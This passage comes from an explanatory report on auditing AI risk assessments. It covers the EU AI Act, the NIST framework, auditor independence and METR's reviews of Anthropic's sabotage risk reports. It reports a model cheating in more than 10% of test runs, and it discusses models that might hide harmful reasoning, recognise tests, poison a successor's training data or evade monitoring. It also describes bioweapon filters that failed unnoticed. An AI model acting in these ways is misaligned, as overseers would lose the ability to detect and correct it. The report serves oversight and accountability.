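Sometimes accepting the remaining risk is the right response. The person who accepts it should have authority over the system and answer for the consequences, which excludes the auditor and the builder. A ward manager could accept a minor finding, and the medical director a significant one, as long as the total risk stays within the tolerance. Only the board should be able to accept risk above that level. Each acceptance should have a reason and an expiry date, since a risk that was acceptable for six weeks can otherwise become permanent.

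Anthropic gives this power to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its safety policy. They approve each of the company's risk reports and decide whether the assessment is good enough to support its plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models. This arrangement is weaker than the hospital's because, in ordinary cases, the executive responsible for Anthropic's revenue also accepts the risk on behalf of the public.

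### Article 9, the NIST framework and safety cases

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life and to review and update this work regularly. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also add any risks that monitoring reveals after release and take measures against them. It must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand.

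Article 9 therefore provides for feedback from monitoring, but it doesn't require an independent audit. It also covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a ward has no time to read the drafts, for example, the provider can redesign the screen but can't hire more doctors. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that the Act gives limited guidance on how to make requirements such as accuracy measurable.

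An audit fits under Measure, one of four functions in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the US standards institute, published in January 2023. Under Map, an organisation describes how it will use a system and identifies the risks. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks through regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The audit's findings feed into the decisions under Manage, where the organisation decides what to do about the risks, including whether to go ahead at all, and documents the residual risk. Govern covers the responsibilities and policies behind this work.

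NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The hospital's corrected error rate falls under "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination, and its corrected catch rate falls under "human-AI configuration", which includes relying too much on a system's output. The profile suggests actions for each risk but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

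The effect of a finding is easiest to see in a safety case. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. The hospital's main claim might be that no more than five serious errors a month get past its clinicians. This depends on two smaller claims, that one draft in 1,000 contains an error and that clinicians catch 90% of errors. Five errors a month would have got through if only the error rate had been wrong, and three if only the catch rate had been wrong. Both totals are within the limit, but with both rates wrong, the main claim no longer holds.

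Benbouzid and colleagues favour having developers write out their argument that a system is safe, because auditors can then challenge the argument's assumptions as well as check whether the system meets the developers' own definition of quality. But people who set out to make that argument may not look very hard for evidence against it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best public example of this exchange began in 2025, when Anthropic wrote something close to a safety case. It argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 taking autonomous actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while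 working on them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its report but let METR read them (Anthropic, 2025). METR also saw an internal team's review of the report, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own assessment would depend on. To check Anthropic's answers, METR interviewed an employee who had not seen them. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for each new model.

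METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident in some of its arguments. A model might learn in training not to write down its reasoning about harmful goals, in which case the absence of such reasoning would be weak evidence that it had no harmful goals. It might also recognise a test without writing that it had. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the sabotage for some of the nine routes.

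One correction came directly from the checklist. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR listed 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier version of its review. In the final version it listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. The review changed several inputs to the risk assessment but not its conclusion.

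METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) accepted the same conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, with more reservations. METR read five redacted passages and asked more than two dozen questions. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't hide harmful goals from the company's tests. In METR's own work, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks, and METR suspected other misbehaviour had gone undetected. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to decide before release can't have that evidence.

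In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) went further and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests for this had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

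Three employees said this was likely and two that it was already possible. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. The other 15 had settled on the lowest option, "Unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. The results would have looked the same if all 15 had thought the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, surveying more people and using neutral wording. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. It expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer.

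METR did not review the sections of that report on chemical and biological weapons, where a bigger mistake later emerged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in August that the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not worked for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so nobody could have found the problem in the usual records.

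Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still changed its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. It wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. The February report had assessed the filters but had not considered the contractor platforms. Testing the main product would never have exposed this, so the register has to cover every place a model runs.

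Anthropic has since agreed to work with METR on an independent review of three cybersecurity incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether and when the company would publish METR's findings in full.

### Harms without probabilities

The hospital can count wrong doses, but critics of numerical risk assessment object that many AI harms can't be given probabilities. Assessors have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Attackers change their methods when a defence works, so last year's rate may not predict next year's. Other harms, such as humiliating or unfair treatment, are hard to put on the same scale as a financial loss. A score in a risk register can hide how little assessors know. If they rate likelihood and impact from one to five and multiply them, an almost certain event with moderate effects and a moderately likely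 disaster both score 15.

Any single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe is mostly guesswork, as critics say, but an audit can correct a risk assessment that contains no such figure. METR put no probability on sabotage, and it still found an argument that was too broad and an answer that was wrong. Auditors can also measure events earlier in the chain of harm. A developer can count how often a model cheats, or how many of its conversations bypass the filters, even though nobody knows how often it will contribute to a catastrophe.

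Verbal ratings such as "very low" and "low" have no agreed thresholds, so an outsider can't check whether a finding justified moving from one to the other. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company attributed the change to recent incidents but thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was cautious, but with ratings this loosely defined, a company could also lower one on equally weak grounds.

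METR also criticized the Opus 4.6 report because Anthropic hadn't specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before this counted as evidence of dangerous goals. A developer can fix this without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, by stating beforehand which results would change its decision. For example, it could commit to not using a model internally if the model evades monitoring in more than one in 100 planted tests.

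### When auditors check their own estimates

An auditor who explains a problem well usually knows how to fix it, and the audited team will want that advice. An auditor who gives enough of it becomes a co-author of the risk assessment and later has to audit it. Accountants call this a self-review threat, since auditors who review their own work have a reason to find it sound.

If the hospital copies the auditors' figure of 15 errors a month into its risk assessment, the same auditors will be checking their own number when they return a year later. They would do better to hand over the data and the method and let the medical director's staff calculate the new figure. Someone other than the original auditors should carry out the retest, or at least re-read a sample of the drafts. The auditors can point out that the assessment has no evidence on long drug lists, but they shouldn't write the missing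 passage, choose the repair or set the tolerance.

METR's reviews come fairly close to this line. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information, and assessed the report after Anthropic had done so. The shorter list of issues therefore partly reflects how well Anthropic responded to METR. In 2026, METR addressed this by publishing two reviews each time, one of the report it first received and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends that readers refer to the original review, which shows what the developer got wrong before it had any help.

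METR has also tried assessing the risk itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. With this approach, METR is not limited to the questions a developer chooses, but a different organisation should audit the assessment because METR wrote it.

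## Who should carry out the audit, and what access do they need?

Someone who did not write a risk assessment should audit it, but that still leaves many possible auditors. Insiders usually have more access, while outsiders can usually criticise more freely. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) concludes that every way of assessing AI involves a trade-off between access and credibility. Most proposals for who should audit AI are attempts to get more of one without losing too much of the other.

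### The three lines model

Banks and many other large organisations divide responsibility for risk among three groups. Auditors call this the three lines model.

The first line is the teams that own the risk, because their work creates it and they operate the controls. At the hospital, these are the clinicians who sign the summaries and the IT staff who run the discharge assistant. The second line oversees them by setting rules, questioning decisions and watching the results. The clinical safety committee does this at the hospital. Both lines answer to management. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks the other two. The hospital's internal auditors would ask whether clinicians check the doses and whether the committee would notice if the clinicians stopped.

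The second line (risk management and compliance) can't replace the third (internal audit) because it helps design the controls it would have to audit. If the safety committee approved the screen with the "confirm all" button, for example, its members have a motive to believe the button does no harm.

Reporting to the board protects auditors only if the board also controls their budget and appoints and dismisses their head. Otherwise a medical director who disliked a finding could cut the team the following year. The protection is also weak where the chief executive dominates the board. In a 2024 analysis cited by Gomez and colleagues, Jonas Schuett warned that internal auditors would struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led AI companies.

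OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership, belongs to the second line. A third line is harder to find at AI developers. Gomez and colleagues report that these companies commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone checks a company's governance as a whole or whether it follows its own safety framework.

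### In-house, shared or outsourced

Internal auditors need not all be employees. In what Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing, an employee, the chief audit executive, leads the work and brings in outside specialists. A company can also outsource the whole function. The table follows Gomez and colleagues' comparison of independence and secrecy, and adds the likely effects on expertise and cost.

| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
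|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Auditors' careers depend on the company | Outsiders can challenge insiders, but an employee is in charge | Fewer personal ties, but the provider wants to keep the contract |
| Expertise | Good knowledge of the organisation, perhaps few rare technical skills | Specialists join when an audit needs them | Experience from other companies, but more to learn about this one |
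| Secrecy | Sensitive information stays inside | The chief audit executive can limit what each outsider sees | Outsiders need access to all the evidence |
| Cost | Salaries all year round | A small permanent team, plus fees | Fees for every audit, plus staff time to brief the provider |

Gomez and colleagues consider co-sourcing the most flexible option, and it would suit the hospital. The hospital can't justify a full-time specialist in language models, but its head of internal audit could hire one for three weeks, along with a pharmacist from another hospital. The pharmacist matters more, since the audit's main question is whether a dose is right.

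When a company outsources its internal audit function, the provider still works for the board and its reports normally stay inside the company, so the work isn't a third-party audit for the public's benefit. An AI developer whose failures could hurt people far outside the company therefore needs both internal auditors and external auditors who can publish their findings.

### What each kind of access can answer

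Auditors should request the access they need to answer their questions. The most restricted kind is black-box access, in which they see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them look inside the model, as *The limits of black box evaluations* explains. Auditors can answer many important questions without either, by reading documents or asking people.

| Access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
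|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can a tester get the model to give dangerous advice? | Why it gave the advice, and whether untested prompts would work better |
| Versions before release, or without filters | What could the model do if the filters failed? | Whether the version on sale is the same model |
| Model internals | Does the model have an ability that it conceals in tests? | How people use the model |
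| Training and test records | Did training reward the model for hiding its reasoning? | Whether the records are complete |
| Policies, minutes and logs | Who approved the release, and did the controls run? | Whether anyone felt free to object |
| Staff interviews | Do people follow the policy when a deadline is close? | Facts that staff don't know or won't disclose |

Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence for internal auditors into structural (such as organisation charts and safety policies), procedural (such as control designs), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (such as code and logs). Technical information is the strongest evidence of whether a control works, and it is also the most damaging to leak.

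Interviews cost little and reveal little worth stealing, so companies have few good reasons to refuse them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* provides a structure for them. Assessors first draw up a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, then ask each person questions designed to show whether they did their part. This can reveal a task that everyone assumed was someone else's. At the hospital, IT and ward staff might each think the other checks new versions of the assistant.

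### Why black-box access is not enough

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts to a model will miss too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) summarises the paper as claiming that rigorous independent evaluation requires information about training and deployment.

The argument for giving auditors more than the ability to prompt a model is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. An auditor who can see the model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and use this to search for failures. An auditor who can retrain a copy of the model may be able to bring out hidden abilities. Records of training and earlier tests suggest where to look. For example, if the developer's staff found that a model behaved oddly when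 a user mentioned the police, an outside team with only a week would do well to start there.

Later experiments partly support this. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent detected many more of the harmful models when it could also use the retraining data and other tools. The evidence for reading a model's internals is weaker, because tools for doing so helped less in AuditBench than the best prompting tools. The experiments used different models and methods, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but an auditor who could get either training records or access to internals, but not both, would probably do better to ask for the records.

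Black-box access is still enough for some findings. Anyone who gets a chatbot to recommend ten times the right dose has shown that it can do so, even without seeing the weights. Showing that a system won't fail is harder, so a public interface is much more useful to a system's critics than to an auditor whom the developer asks to vouch for it.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates advanced models, notes that several companies have let third parties test models before release, but do so voluntarily. Researchers without such an arrangement also take a legal risk, since a company's terms of use may forbid the testing they want to do. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* points out that people who look for flaws in ordinary software have legal protections and rewards that evaluators of general-purpose AI lack.

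### Secrets and compromises

Companies give two main reasons for restricting access. Information about safeguards could help an attacker, and information about training methods or computing power could help a competitor. The theft of a model's weights would create both problems, since the thief could run the model without the company's filters.

An auditor with access to several leading companies would be an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026), the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up substantial credit. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A similar mistake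 could have been very serious if the data had included the weights of an unreleased model.

Confidentiality is a reason to control auditors' access more than a reason to refuse it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers who test their defences, under contracts that control who sees what. Several of these arrangements would work for AI.

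In an on-site review, auditors work in the company's offices on its computers, so the sensitive files never leave. But the auditors depend on the company's equipment, and staff can see which files they open. Gomez and colleagues also discuss clean rooms, which are closed environments for examining sensitive material, and limits on how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve. These limits make bulk theft harder, but tight limits would also prevent auditors from searching millions of logs for the few relevant ones.

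In tiered access, the most sensitive material goes to the fewest people. One member of an audit team might read the training details under a strict confidentiality agreement, then tell the others whether the details support the company's claim. The conclusion rests on one person's judgement, so it would be sensible to give two people access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The auditors would then have to audit that AI too, particularly if it runs on the model whose safety is in question.

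With a redacted report, auditors can see the evidence but publish only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the published conclusions, so they need to know at least how much was redacted and whether the conclusions depend on it.

### Four levels of assurance

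Two auditors can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of checking. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, meaning companies whose models are at most a year behind the most capable.

| Level | What the auditors take on trust | Feasible now? | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company tells them; they can mainly judge a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice | All frontier AI, as a starting point |
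| AAL-2 | Less of what the company tells them, because they see more private information and examine risks across the company | It is a near-term goal | Developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Still less, across all the relevant systems, processes and risks | No | Early pilots at the leading companies |
| AAL-4 | So little that they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter | No | Later pilots, once the methods exist |

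The levels describe how far readers can rely on the auditors' conclusions, not how safe the company is. For example, an AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that a developer is careless.

The failed bioweapon filters at Anthropic show how much the audit level can matter. An AAL-1 audit of the main product would have missed them, while an auditor who looked across the whole company might have asked for a list of every platform where the model ran. That list would help only if it were honest and complete. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need a way to confirm that no other platform existed, even if the company wanted to hide one. Nobody can yet do this for a company that runs models on hundreds of thousands of chips, so Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilots instead of recommending the upper levels immediately.

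AAL-2 seems a reasonable target for the leading companies, since auditors can start with methods that other industries already use. But auditors at that level could still miss deception by a company determined to deceive them. This matters for governments that want to rely on audits to enforce a limit on AI development, since a company that breaks such a limit has a strong reason to hide it.

### How auditors lose their independence

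Access is of little value if the auditor is afraid to use it. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* uses the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to explain why auditors need rules on independence. Andersen was selling consulting services to the energy company Enron while auditing it, so a harsh audit would have put its consulting fees at risk as well as its audit fee.

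Payment is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence, but a company can influence an auditor in other ways. It can approach several auditors and pick the most lenient. It can limit the scope to the finished model, so that nobody looks at how staff used it before release, or allow so little time that the auditors find only obvious faults. It may also have the right to block the report. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these contracts give developers considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

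The need for future access creates a subtler pressure. An evaluator whose whole business depends on invitations from four or five companies can't easily offend one of them. Other organisations are less dependent. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood wrote that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its survival.

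Donations can remove an auditor's dependence on fees. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But donors can't give METR access to a company's records.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that companies use standard terms, which would make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor. They also recommend a cooling-off period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. Companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft report, but not to shape its conclusions. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One option is for all developers to pay into a pool that an independent body uses to hire auditors. A trial with environmental auditors in India suggests that a change of this kind can help.

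The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent evaluation organisations, has issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A shared minimum strengthens evaluators in negotiations, because it is harder for a company to replace an evaluator that insists on the right to publish if the others insist on it too. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a company can still hire an evaluator that ignores it. The standard also doesn't cover the quality of the tests, so an evaluation with weak tests could meet it.

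Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors for competence, through a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for different specialties. A firm might qualify to test a model's hacking ability but not to assess a company's safety culture. Firms that lack a skill could subcontract or form a consortium. Accreditation can do harm if it sets a low standard, because a company could cite the auditor's accreditation as proof of a good audit.

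Someone therefore has to check the auditors. In the United States, Congress responded to Enron by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. It could repeat part of an audit, or read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditors' conclusion.

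Letting an oversight body withdraw accreditation from auditors who are too lenient is the most convincing of the remedies, since it gives them a reason not to be. It will be hard to use at first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that assessors' methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. If only three firms could audit a leading developer, withdrawing accreditation from one would leave two, and the oversight body might hesitate.

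### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* surveyed the designs that policymakers and companies were proposing. Some would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would create a market of independent organisations that certify models against specific claims, establish a single testing body, have a government body approve systems before release, or place outsiders inside AI companies. The analysis warns that a badly designed assessment scheme could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites as an example a New York City law on hiring tools whose scope was apparently too narrow to change what employers did.

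The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to the last of these designs, which would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. They could also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This access would let them answer several questions that they could not answer by testing a finished model. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

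Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, drew attention to the funding. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of Anthropic's fees. But it advises businesses on using AI and has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a damning report on a model it uses so heavily would be awkward for both companies. Its position uncomfortably resembles Arthur Andersen's, and Anthropic would have done better to start with an evaluator that isn't a major customer.

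METR comes closer to that description. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

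The team's six members have Anthropic's laptops, office space and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, sets out the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

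These terms are much better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic did neither, but that is little reassurance, because a blocked review might never have become known.

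A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), published in the legal journal Just Security, asked whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. Some critics had already concluded that it wouldn't. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

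The strongest objection is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR also can't stop a release, and Anthropic decides which evaluators to let in. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. METR once stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

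SE Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because METR has since published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

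Private access affected the findings. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described an overall speedup above two as plausible. An outsider with only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

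The public can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment began in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

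Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to worry about redacted evidence even if METR is entirely independent. She argues that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled method for measuring it. A financial auditor can keep the client's records secret because other accountants know what the audit involved and what a clean opinion means. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently, but they can't examine it while it stays secret.

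## What do laws, standards and voluntary agreements require?

METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and the company can end the arrangement. Few laws yet require developers to accept outside auditors. The EU's AI Act will let providers of most listed high-risk uses do their own assessments, and legislators have postponed even that requirement. Illinois has enacted a law requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers. At the federal level in the United States, six large AI companies have promised to hire auditors but face no penalty if they don't.

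### High-risk systems in the EU

The first of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, legislators postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that providers would depend on were not ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applicants' CVs, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

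From those dates, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before its system reaches the market. Some providers may use internal control, meaning they check their own work. Others need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess such products. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the amended rules for products.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
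|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify faces in a crowd | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| All other listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider |
| Regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires, which for most medical devices is a notified body |

Internal control has three steps, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. Outsiders don't normally see the evidence unless an authority asks for it.

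According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. It can also ask for the training and test data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model.

Only the notified body's assessment is an audit in the sense used here. A company that sells a CV sorter, for example, can decide for itself whether the product complies, through a procedure called internal control. Nobody independent has to check the product before employers start using it. The Commission can change this without a new law by extending the notified-body procedure to the other listed uses. Before doing so, it has to consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

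The rules for products are less settled. Including high-risk AI in a product doesn't by itself mean the manufacturer needs a notified body. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on official standards instead, it may still do so, provided it also applies standards that cover the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies approved under product law can assess the AI as well, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because product law already gives equal protection, so a medical device manufacturer can't yet know exactly what its assessment will cover.

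A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that result from a system continuing to learn after release are exempt if the provider planned them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. A vendor that replaces the language model inside a high-risk product could well need a new assessment, since it can rarely predict how the new model will behave.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same type without a conformity assessment until it changes the design significantly. A CV sorter launched in November 2027 could therefore go unassessed for years. Sellers of generative systems may benefit less than others because they change their products often. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

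A provider or deployer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company whose model carries systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require an outsider to do any of the evaluation.

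However, the Commission can now demand information from a company, gain access to its model to evaluate it, and order a recall. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could allow a thorough audit, but the Commission decides when to use them, so a company can release a model without being audited.

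The rules on outside evaluation come from a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out one way for companies to meet their duties under the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they comply. Signing gives companies less protection than they might expect, because the amending regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption of conformity.

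Signatories must let qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access evaluators should get, which goes far beyond the public interface and includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safety measures.

A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't secure any after reasonable efforts. The first exemption makes sense for a minor update, but the company makes the initial judgement that the models are comparable. The second could matter a good deal while so few organisations can test frontier models securely, and it gives companies little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators.

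The code also suggests that companies clearly divide responsibility for overseeing systemic risk and for assurance, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Assurance here means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's risk assessment and safeguards are adequate. An internal audit function can provide it, with outside help where appropriate. This is close to the third line described earlier, although "appropriate" gives the company a lot of discretion over whether to use outside help.

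Before releasing a model, signatories to the code must send a report on its systemic risks and how they have reduced them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. The code doesn't require them to publish the full report.

The July amendment also gave the AI Office powers over AI systems. These apply mainly where one company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model. Regulated products are among the exceptions. The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to a system. It can appoint independent auditors to help. To make a company cooperate, it can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including the company's name and any fine.

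As written, these are the strongest audit powers in the Act, and an evaluator like METR has no comparable powers. The Act's powers will be of limited use at first because the duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply.

### State laws in the United States

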